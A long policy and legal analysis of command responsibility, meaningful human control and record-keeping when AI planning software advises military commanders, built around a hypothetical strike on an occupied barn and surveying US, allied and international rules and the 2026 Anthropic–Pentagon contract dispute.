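*Command responsibility and failure to act*, a legal summary from the International Committee of the Red Cross, distinguishes a commander's fault in ordering something unlawful from the fault of failing to stop subordinates from committing crimes. Lawyers call the second kind command responsibility. A bad plan usually raises questions about the commander's own decision, where the main duty is to take precautions.

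Article 57 of *Additional Protocol I of 1977*, the main treaty on precaution, requires constant care for civilians in all military operations, so it covers a plan to move a bridge as well as a plan to shell a building. Its detailed rules on attacks bind "those who plan or decide upon an attack", including staff officers. They must do everything feasible to verify that the objective is military, and choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm to a minimum. They must also refrain from an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. If it later becomes clear that the objective is not military or that the harm would be excessive, the force must cancel or suspend the attack.

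A speaker at a round table held by IIHL (2021), a humanitarian law institute in Sanremo, described precaution as a continuous duty that falls on whoever has the authority and practical ability to act. Some states have declared that certain precautions apply only at or above a certain level of command, but the speaker saw no basis for this in the treaty.

Command responsibility depends on what a superior knew about subordinates' crimes. The tests differ:

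| Rule | Applies to | What the superior must have known |
|---|---|---|
| Additional Protocol I, article 86 | Any superior | Knew, or had information that should have led to that conclusion |
| Rome Statute, article 28(a) | Military commanders, and anyone effectively acting as one | Knew, or should have known in the circumstances |
| Rome Statute, article 28(b) | Other superiors, such as civilian officials | Knew, or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated it |

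Under both Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions and the Rome Statute, which created the International Criminal Court, the superior must also have failed to take the measures within his or her power. Article 87 of the protocol adds a duty to prevent, suppress and report breaches. A defence minister who approves a plan doesn't automatically get the Rome Statute's more lenient test for civilians, because the stricter test also covers anyone who effectively acts as a military commander. The United States has joined neither treaty, but the ICRC regards a similar rule on superiors as customary law, which also binds states outside the treaties.

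The International Criminal Court (2009) interpreted "should have known" as a form of negligence in a preliminary ruling on Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese militia leader. Under this reading, a commander has to actively inquire about the troops' conduct, even without a report of a crime, and is excused for not knowing only if he or she has been diligent. International Justice Monitor objected that the judges had relied on a passage from an earlier Yugoslavia tribunal judgment that was rejected on appeal. But the judges also cited the statute's drafting history, so the duty to inquire doesn't rest on that passage alone.

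The International Criminal Court acquitted Bemba on appeal in 2018, holding that a commander is not to blame for failing to do something he or she had no power to do. Judges must also consider what the commander knew, or should have known, at the time.

Command responsibility is hard to apply to planning software because a program isn't a subordinate and can't commit a crime, but it becomes relevant when a person misuses the program. Suppose a log shows that one officer dismissed 40 warnings about civilians in a night, spending four seconds on each. A commander who saw that log would have good reason to investigate. It is less clear whether a commander "had" this information if it sat unopened among thousands of other entries, and a linked planning model gives commanders access to far more facts than they could read.

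### One plan and six people

Suppose the software recommends crossing the river at the farm track, with a barrage on a barn beside the far bank that the staff expect to hold an enemy lookout post. Families who fled the town are sleeping in the barn. The software estimates civilian harm from a four-month-old population survey that has no entry for the barn, so it treats the number of people there as zero and marks the risk as low. It has also filtered out a slower crossing at a ford upstream, which would need no barrage. The brigade fires on the barn and kills people inside.

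| Person | Could see | Could change |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | That the program reads a missing entry as zero | The program, months earlier |
| Data owner | That the survey was out of date | The survey, or a warning attached to it |
| Planner | The risk score and, two clicks away, the survey's date | The draft plan and the options shown |
| Legal adviser | The target list and the risk score | The advice to the commander |
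| Brigade commander | A summary slide and two options | The choice, the timing and the order to fire |
| Division commander | A one-page request for approval | The approval, the deadline and the loan of a drone |

The developer knew the program's weakness but did not know about this barn. Article 57 probably doesn't apply to someone who wrote general software months before anyone planned the attack, though a contract or domestic law might. The data owner knew that the survey was old but did not know that an artillery plan would depend on it.

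Only the planner could easily have seen both how old the survey was and how the brigade was using it, but the planner had hundreds of other entries to check. A label reading "survey four months old, no data for this building" would have passed the data owner's knowledge up to the commander.

Article 82 of the protocol requires states to make legal advisers available to commanders, but it gives the advisers no veto. If the screen wrongly shows that a barn is empty, the adviser may give an opinion that would be correct only if it were. The adviser can do more by asking where the occupancy figure came from.

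The two commanders saw the least detail but had the most power. The brigade commander could have asked for a crossing that needed no barrage, and the division commander could have lent a drone to look at the barn. If the plan went to the division for approval, the division commander also decided upon the attack, and so had a duty of precaution too.

Perhaps none of the six committed a crime. Under article 85, attacking civilians is a grave breach only if someone does it wilfully. Some courts have read that word to include recklessness, but an ordinary mistake isn't wilful. If no subordinate committed a crime, the commander can't be guilty of failing to prevent one. But The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Duty of commanders* explains that a commander can violate humanitarian law without committing a war crime as the International Criminal Court defines it.

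The state is also responsible under Article 91 for everything its armed forces do, and it may owe compensation if it broke the rules. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) warns that states keep this legal responsibility while increasingly relying on companies for models, data infrastructure and interfaces. A supplier's system can then set the limits of an operation. In the barn example, the developer's treatment of missing data determined which buildings counted as empty.

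### Does AI open a responsibility gap?

In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias wrote about a "responsibility gap" with machines that learn, because their makers and operators can't fully predict what they will do. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a study of language models in military decisions, applies the term to software that only advises. It warns that sharing a decision between people and AI can obscure who is responsible for it.

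*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) distinguishes more precisely between four responsibility gaps, following the philosophers Santoni de Sio and Mecacci. All four could arise at the barn. There is a culpability gap if everyone made a small, excusable mistake. There is a moral accountability gap if the commander can't explain why the ford was missing from the list, and a public accountability gap if the army can't explain it to the families. An active responsibility gap exists before anyone fires, because nobody has the job of checking the survey's age. This last gap is the easiest for an army to close, because it can assign that job to someone.

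People may also use software to avoid a judgement they should make themselves. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) calls this "moral outsourcing" and expects it when decision-makers are under stress and the system looks objective. The risk is plausible and similar to automation bias, but the paper doesn't measure how often it happens.

Madeleine Clare Elish described a different danger in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, when an automated system fails, the nearest operator can absorb the blame, even if they had very little control, and this protects the system and the organisation behind it. In the barn case, the person blamed would probably be the planner, whose name is on the draft and who could have opened the survey.

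Both can happen in the same case. The commander relies on a risk score instead of asking about the barn, and afterwards the army blames the planner who accepted the score. The default setting and the decision to buy the software get little attention.

### Tracking and tracing

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for "meaningful human control" in 2018. Under the tracking condition, a system must respond to the relevant facts and to people's reasons for acting. Under the tracing condition, someone involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do and recognise their responsibility for the result.

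Developers can test tracking by changing a fact and seeing whether the plan changes. If they enter 30 people in the barn and the program drops the barrage, it responds to the risk to civilians. If they delete the entry and the program restores the barrage with a "low risk" label, it is treating missing information as evidence of low risk. It then meets the tracking condition only when the data are complete, which is a serious weakness in war.

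Tracing also fails if the developer understands the program and the commander accepts responsibility for the attack, but no one does both. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* allows an institution, as well as a person, to do both. That is realistic for large systems, but it makes the condition easier to meet formally, since someone in a big army will usually understand the software. The people using the software need that knowledge too.

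These conditions can distinguish cases that the terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" don't. The commander at the barn was in the loop, yet the system met neither condition. Software that reroutes fuel trucks without approval could meet both if it responds to the state of the roads and the staff's priorities, and if the officer who set its limits understands how it works.

### Is the commander who approves fully responsible?

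In the traditional military view, the commander who approves a plan is fully responsible for it, so there is no gap in responsibility. Commanders have always relied on maps they didn't draw and reports they couldn't check. This clear rule also gives them a strong reason to ask questions and stops them from blaming the machine.

*Meaningful Human Command* (2026), a paper on military robots, offers a version of this reply based on mission command. A commander delegates authority to a machine within an overall intent, and accountability rests on the whole unit's controls, norms and doctrine instead of one person's ability to override the machine. This is closer to how a headquarters works. But a court can't imprison a whole unit, and individuals can easily escape responsibility when it is shared across a team, so the approach needs a named person responsible for each check.

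The reply is right that the commander should be answerable even for somebody else's mistake. The commander should have to explain the decision, stop any further harm and help to put things right. But blame depends on what the commander could reasonably have done. The 2009 ruling expressly rejects strict liability (guilt without fault).

Suppose the brigade commander has 20 minutes to approve a plan with 220 entries. If checking the source of each entry takes a minute, the commander can check 20. If one entry is wrong and the commander has no clue which, the chance of finding it is about 9 per cent. If the software picks out the six entries that affect civilians, the commander can check them all in six minutes. The same commander with the same deadline may therefore be likely to miss a mistake in one system but find it easily in another.

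The barn might look like this to a commander with 20 minutes:

| What the commander could find out | Is the commander to blame? |
|---|---|
| The screen shows that the survey is old, and a drone could check the barn in 15 minutes | Yes, if the brigade fires without checking |
| The screen shows that the survey is old, but the nearest drone is an hour away | Perhaps, depending on the alternatives |
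| The screen says "no civilians" and hides the missing entry | Probably not |
| The screen says the same, but an earlier strike has exposed the fault | Yes, unless someone has fixed it or checked the barn |

The second case, in which the commander knows of the doubt but can't resolve it, is the hardest. If the ford would serve the mission almost as well, choosing it is a feasible way to reduce the danger, and firing on the barn is hard to defend. But if the software has filtered out the ford, the commander may not know there was an alternative. Offering several real courses of action therefore protects civilians as well as being convenient for the commander.

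In the third case, attention should move to whoever accepted software that treats missing data as zero, and to whoever set the 20-minute limit. That may be the same commander. Someone who cuts a two-hour review to 20 minutes without an urgent reason can't fairly use lack of time as an excuse. If the division imposed the deadline because enemy tanks were approaching, the excuse is much stronger.

It makes sense to hold the commander fully responsible if that means the commander must answer for the plan. But putting all the blame on commanders would punish them for mistakes they had no chance of finding, and would give developers and senior officials less reason to make those mistakes visible.

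### The record an investigator needs

An investigator can separate these cases only with a record of what the commander had available at the time. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* recommends logs that show what an operator could see when approving a decision, as well as the decision itself. For the barn, a useful record would include the following:

| Item | Example | What it helps to establish |
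|---|---|---|
| Plan version | Version 31, saved as a fixed copy | Which plan the commander approved |
| Data state | Population survey four months old, no entry for the barn | Whether information was missing or ignored |
| Model state | Software version, settings, instructions and original output | Why the program marked the risk as low |
| Options shown and filtered out | Farm track and town shown, ford removed as too slow | Whether the commander knew of a safer option |
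| Edits | Planner delayed the barrage by ten minutes | Who changed the machine's draft |
| Reasons for rejection | "Town crossing too exposed to enemy fire" | What the commander weighed |
| Approval | Brigade commander, 20:40, summary slide and target list opened | Who decided, when, and what they had in front of them |

The original output matters because an investigator may not be able to reproduce it. Language models can give different answers to the same question, and the supplier may have replaced the model by the time the inquiry starts.

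A commander who approves a plan in 40 seconds may already know it well from the wargame. Approval times therefore need careful interpretation, and the record should also cover earlier briefings.

Armies already keep part of this record by hand. Under the U.S. Army's 2014 manual, since replaced, the operations officer normally provides a recorder for the wargame, and the intelligence section may have another for the enemy side. The staff note the strengths and weaknesses found at each event, the reasons for each action, and any changes to the assumptions. They also add the results of any further analysis the commander requests.

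The recorder's main job is to help the staff coordinate the operation and write the order, and how detailed the notes are depends on the time available. The notes wouldn't normally cover options that a program discarded before the wargame, or show which version of a survey the staff used. But a recorder can write down that the supply officer objected and why the commander disagreed, which a software log would miss unless somebody typed it in. A headquarters should keep both, with the software saving versions and screens while a person records the reasons.

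### When an update erases the evidence

A plan that updates itself can make a careful commander look reckless if the system keeps only the current version. Suppose a brigade commander approves version 31 at 20:40, when the screen shows no civilians in a barn. The guns fire at 21:45. At 22:15 a patrol reports families in the barn, and the linked model marks it as occupied and turns its risk score red. An investigator who opens the plan the next morning will see the 20:40 approval beside a red warning that did not appear until 22:15.

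Conversely, the commander may approve the barrage despite a red warning, which a later update removes because nobody is in the barn any more. The commander may then escape blame for ignoring the danger, because the record no longer shows the warning.

A saved copy of the approved version and its data solves both problems. The record also needs to show when each report arrived and when someone opened it. If the patrol's report had reached the headquarters at 21:30, the brigade would have had 15 minutes to cancel the barrage. If nobody opened it until 21:50, the investigator would need to ask who was supposed to be watching.

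### Secrecy and the work of logging

An enemy could use a complete record to learn which options the brigade rejected and which warnings it tends to ignore, so the army has good reason to classify it. But secrecy can also protect the army from embarrassment. The Pentagon's inquiry into the Minab school strike was still unpublished months after the investigator submitted his findings.

One compromise is to keep the record secret but give an outside inspector a digital fingerprint of it, which is a short code calculated from the file. If someone later altered the file, it would produce a different code, so the inspector could check for changes without holding a copy of the record. The fingerprint wouldn't show whether the record was complete to begin with, so the inspector would still need the right to read it after a serious incident.

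Suppliers may object that logs reveal trade secrets. An army can address this by writing a contract that requires the supplier to preserve each version of the model and give cleared investigators access to it. Without such a clause, the army may have to answer for a decision it can't reconstruct.

Keeping the record could also take up a lot of the staff's time. If a plan changes 30 times an hour, writing a one-minute explanation for each of the day's 720 changes would take 12 hours. If the software logs every change automatically and people explain only the six that go to the commander, the work takes six minutes. Storage is less of a problem at headquarters, because 720 saved versions at an assumed 5 megabytes each take up 3.6 gigabytes, which fits on a memory card. Sending that much data could overload a field radio, so units would have to store their logs locally and send them later, at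 some risk of losing them in the fighting.

Officers may also speak less freely if they expect a prosecutor to read every word. A supply officer with doubts about a plan might keep quiet, or might object to everything for self-protection. Aviation has a similar problem with reports of mistakes, and many countries limit how employers and courts can use them. An army could likewise bar the use of honest objections in discipline or promotion, while keeping the approvals open to any investigator.

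## What do current rules require of human control over planning?

Few rules require a person to choose between plans. The strictest rules on military AI apply to weapons that select and attack targets, which planning software does not do. Rules broad enough to cover planning software mostly state principles and seldom require anyone outside the armed forces to check compliance.

### The American weapons directive

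The main US rule on human control is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires weapons with autonomous functions to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not apply to systems that aren't weapons, so it does not cover a program that recommends the farm-track crossing and drafts the barrage, as long as people fire the guns. The same program might count as part of a weapon system if it could send fire orders straight to a robotic launcher.

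The detailed requirements for weapons do not apply to planning tools, even to a tool that influences how a whole division attacks. Developers must test a weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must stay within the time and area its commander intended, and if it can't, it must break off or request the operator's input. Its controls must show which actions the operator performs and which the system performs. Unless an exemption applies, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before development and three before fielding, and a substantially changed version needs approval again.

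The directive is the department's own policy, so the department can rewrite it. On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and annual reviews after that. No updated version appears to be public, so the 2023 text is still the version to use. A week after the order, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary that he was concerned a rapid revision could shorten testing and limit commanders' ability to exercise judgement.

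### Policies that reach planning software

In January 2026 the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department, issued an AI strategy that covers planning. It describes Agent Network, a project to give commanders AI-generated options, as running "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The strategy does not require human judgement. It states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how well a system does what people intend. A Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly, may waive any requirement that isn't in a statute.

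Under the strategy, future funding will depend mainly on how much people use each system and on its effect on missions. Usage is a poor guide to control, because a commander who approves every plan and one who rejects half of them may use the tool equally often. The strategy also calls for new commercial models to be in service within 30 days of their public release. A new model may make different mistakes from the old one, so a headquarters that has watched a tool make 300 route changes without a serious mistake would have to start counting again when the model is replaced.

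NSPM-11 applies to all AI in national security, including planning tools. It requires systems to be "controllable", which it defines as people being able to monitor a system and take corrective action. A commander on the loop could meet that standard without approving anything in advance. The memorandum also keeps commanders "responsible and accountable", but in context this refers to its rules on free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and privacy, not to who answers for a military plan in general.

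An older Pentagon memo, from 2021, is more demanding. It set out six tenets of responsible AI, which include verification and real-time monitoring. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported on how ten AI projects, including weapons and tools for tactical decisions, had applied the tenets. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) recounts that most teams had taken at least initial steps. But four of the ten officials surveyed said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the tenets, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.

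Ten projects out of more than 300 are too few to generalise from, and some were at an early stage. The staffing shortfall is more worrying, because the division that helps teams apply the tenets had filled only three of its ten authorised posts. If each person works 220 days a year, the three together have about two days a year for each project. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that the tenets are set out in a memo, not a department instruction.

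Targeting doctrine may be moving towards less direct human control. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, describes an unpublished revision from April 2026 that envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The revision also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas, and calls for ethical guidelines but doesn't supply them. The Pentagon replied that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions". That could include the choice of a course of action, but the Pentagon's statement doesn't define the term. The Department of War's announcement of Agent Network, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, goes further and promises that commanders will stay in charge of "every decision", but it is a press release, not a binding rule.

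### What Congress has passed and proposed

The fiscal 2026 defence law requires the Pentagon to notify Congress when it waives Directive 3000.09, under a section reproduced in AGORA's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*. The notice must describe the weapon, the reason for the waiver and its expected duration, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*. Planning tools never need such a waiver, so these notices will tell Congress nothing about planning. The law also requires a standard framework for assessing the AI models the department uses, as the Institute for Law & AI notes. That framework could cover the model inside a planning tool, but a headquarters with a good model can still give its commander only 20 minutes to decide.

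The House draft for fiscal 2027 comes much closer. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* quotes a provision requiring guidelines for AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions" on the use of force. The provision names operational planning as an example. "Materially influence" should cover a filter that removes the ford before the commander sees the list, but probably not a new route for the fuel trucks. However, the provision only tells the Pentagon to write or revise guidelines, so the Pentagon would still decide what a commander must approve.

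The Senate committee's version concentrates on weapons. It would put the directive's review process into law and spell out what human judgement involves, including supervision, a way to intervene, and records of the data and logic behind target selection (Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). An amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) in June refers to the risks of AI that recommends or attacks targets without meaningful human control, so it extends to decision support, but only for targeting.

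None of these drafts was law by mid-November, when Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the bill's future uncertain after the Democrats' election victory. In early December, Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* still reported doubts about what the bill would contain.

### Britain, NATO, the European Union and China

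The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-education site, compares the British, NATO and American wording. Britain's rules are in Joint Service Publication 936, the Ministry of Defence's directive on AI.

| Text | Covers planning software? | What it asks of people | Force and checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| British JSP 936 (2024) | Yes, as part of AI in defence generally | "Appropriate human oversight" | Binds the ministry, which checks itself |
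| NATO principles (2021, revised 2024) | Yes, in general terms | Appropriate "judgment and care", and clear human responsibility | Political commitment that members apply themselves |
| EU AI Act (2024) | Not if the use is exclusively military | Nothing for such use | Binding law for civilian uses |
| Chinese position papers (2018, 2021) | Mostly about weapons | Human control of weapons and human responsibility | Diplomatic statements with no public check |

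British and NATO rules cover planning, but in broad terms. Wider British doctrine refers to meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement". For a brigade with 12 hours to decide, that ought to mean that a commander compares real options, while for a crew under missile attack it may mean that someone can stop the system. The phrase is sensible, but an inspector would need a more specific test to show that a headquarters had failed to comply.

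If a city used AI to decide which fire engines to send where, the EU's AI Act would treat the software as high-risk. Once the rules for high-risk systems take effect, the people overseeing it must be able to disregard or override its output and must be aware of automation bias. A brigade commander using similar software would not have this protection, because the Act excludes military uses.

China's 2018 paper for the Geneva weapons talks counted a weapon as a concern only if it could not be stopped once started. Few armies would want such a weapon, and a planning program that waits for approval falls well outside this definition. China's 2021 paper covers military AI more broadly and calls for people to keep control of weapons and bear responsibility, but it doesn't specify what a commander must do with a machine's plan.

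### Geneva and other international talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for 13 years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. They agreed on basic elements of a definition in September 2026, according to Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit*. The Science Diplomat reported that on 21 November they agreed to start developing rules and gave experts two years to draw up a text. They left open whether the text will be binding. Qubit's *A Vöröskereszt szerint mielőbb szabályozni kell az autonóm fegyverek használatát* (2026), a Hungarian article based on The Guardian's account, reports that the conference failed to agree on a regulatory instrument. Both reports can be true, because the states agreed to write rules but have not yet agreed on any.

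The Red Cross wants a binding treaty that sets absolute limits, above all on machines that target people. Even that treaty would probably not cover planning. As Outlook India explains, the Red Cross definition covers weapons that select targets and apply force to them without further human intervention, and software that recommends an attack to a person doesn't do this.

Two other processes have a wider scope. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding resolution on AI in the military domain, which affirms that international law applies throughout an AI system's life. The REAIM summits, on responsible AI in the military domain, also produce voluntary texts. At the third summit, in Spain in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present, not including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration that covers human responsibility, clear chains of command, testing and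 training.

Those two countries have talked directly. In September the United States proposed a way for each to notify the other of AI incidents that threaten national security (dpa-AFX's *AI On Track To 'crowd Out' Human Decision-making In Warfare*). After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported his remark, but no written statement from the talks contains the agreement, so officers in either army have no rule to follow. "Involved" also requires very little, since it would cover a clerk who types the request as well as a commander who rejects three plans before writing a fourth.

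### Can a supplier set the limits?

The Pentagon's January strategy required officials to put "any lawful use" language into all contracts for AI services within 180 days. A dispute over this language was already developing with Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude. Anthropic's terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 the Pentagon insisted on any lawful use, and Anthropic refused. President Trump told agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, which restricts the use of its products in defence work.

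Anthropic argued that current models weren't reliable enough to select and attack targets with no person involved, and that the law had not caught up with the surveillance that AI makes possible. The Pentagon replied that it did not intend to use AI for either purpose, but that a private company should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. A commander also can't rely on a tool if its supplier might withdraw permission to use it during a war. Although the Pentagon has the stronger argument about who should make the rules, Anthropic has the stronger one about what happens until someone makes them.

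On 26 March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the designation and the president's order. On 8 April, however, an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a parallel designation, made under another law, while it considered the case. Neither ruling finally decided whether the government had acted lawfully.

The government has since hardened its general position in NSPM-11, which requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system that forces depend on. It directs them to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, with exceptions of up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) expects the memorandum's principles to become contract requirements. One principle bars suppliers from materially changing a system without the government's knowledge and approval. This should help planners, because a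 headquarters could then at least find out when the model behind its plans had changed.

The dispute had little to do with choosing between courses of action. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, listed operational planning among the military uses his company already supported. OpenAI's contracts may come closer to covering that choice. They exclude directing autonomous weapons and "high-stakes automated decisions", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Software that moved the brigade's main effort to the town without the commander's approval would probably break the limit on automated decisions, but software that recommended the move to a tired commander, who approved it in 40 seconds, would not. It is also unclear how these limits fit with "any lawful use", unless they mostly restate what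 law and policy already forbid. Any protection a contract gives the commander's choice also ends when the army changes supplier.

### Do weapons rules miss the important choice?

One argument for new rules is that software can remove options before people choose among them. In the barn example, people approved the target and fired the guns, so the brigade complied with every rule on autonomous weapons. But software had already removed the ford, a crossing that needed no barrage. Some harmful plans also involve no weapon, such as one that sends a battalion across the river without enough fuel to return.

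*Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, makes a related argument about Directive 3000.09. Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande want to extend the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon to software that commands munitions and can select and engage targets without an operator. They favour more autonomy, and want the rules to apply wherever the decision to strike is made. Their formal definition would still exclude a tool that only proposes courses of action. But they also write that the directive should cover any agent whose actions can lead to a kill. That could include the program that schedules fuel, so a workable rule needs the narrower wording of the formal definition.

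Officials can oppose new rules by pointing out that planning is already heavily regulated. The commander may reject any option. The law of war binds those who "plan or decide upon" an attack, whatever software they use. NSPM-11 requires testing of all national-security AI, and the Pentagon promises to test Agent Network. Just Security has published a more limited version of this argument, that the directive needs tighter definitions but not a wholesale overhaul.

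Weapons-style review also faces a practical objection. If 50 of the Pentagon's 300 or more AI projects were planning tools, and each had four major updates a year, some of the department's busiest officials would have to approve 200 updates a year, or about four a week. They would soon be signing without reading, which is the problem the rule was meant to solve.

The defenders are right about authority and law, and the objection to senior review of every tool seems decisive. But existing rules mostly establish who may decide and who is accountable afterwards. They don't ensure that a commander learns what the software removed, how old its data are, or which changes it made overnight. Testing could cover some of this if someone carries it out and tests the right things. Three of the GAO's ten officials were unsure whether anyone would monitor their systems, so a promise of testing isn't yet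 a reason to leave planning out of the rules.

### What the proposals would change

Better testing has the most official backing of the proposals. NSPM-11 ordered standard methods for testing national-security AI within 120 days. For planning, these methods should include changing or deleting a fact, such as the number of people in the barn, to see how the plan changes. Thorough testing could make the 30-day target for new models hard to meet, since a three-week test would leave nine days for everything else.

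Approval thresholds would affect the commander's work more directly. The House provision would give the Pentagon a reason to write them, though it doesn't prescribe any. The rule for the river brigade would be a good start, since it sends a change to anything the commander weighed back to the commander. The thresholds should also require the software to show at least one option that differs in substance from its recommendation, so that the commander can choose between plans rather than only approve one.

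NSPM-11 also requires a training curriculum on what AI systems can and can't do. Such training costs little, and warning people about automation bias helped in the flight-simulation study. It would help an officer who has time to check a plan but doesn't know what to look for. Even with training, an officer who has 20 minutes to check 220 entries would still need fewer entries.

Audits of the target-selection records required by the Senate draft would let an outsider find out why the barn was on the list, but not why the ford was missing from the options. Extending the requirement to discarded courses of action would fill that gap, if the auditors had the staff to read the records. The GAO recommended that the Pentagon address the staff shortage in its responsible-AI division, but the department was unlikely to fill the vacancies.

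Reporting to legislatures needs the most improvement. The House Armed Services Committee's draft includes a programme for reporting AI incidents, but its usefulness for planning will depend on what counts as an incident. NSPM-11 defines "AI incident response" in terms of degraded performance, lost data, malfunctions and attacks. The software in the barn example was working as designed, so nobody would have to report its mistake under a similar definition. A better definition would include any plan that a person had to stop because the software had left out something important. Congress could also ask how many machine-made courses of action commanders approved, changed and rejected, which no armed force currently publishes.
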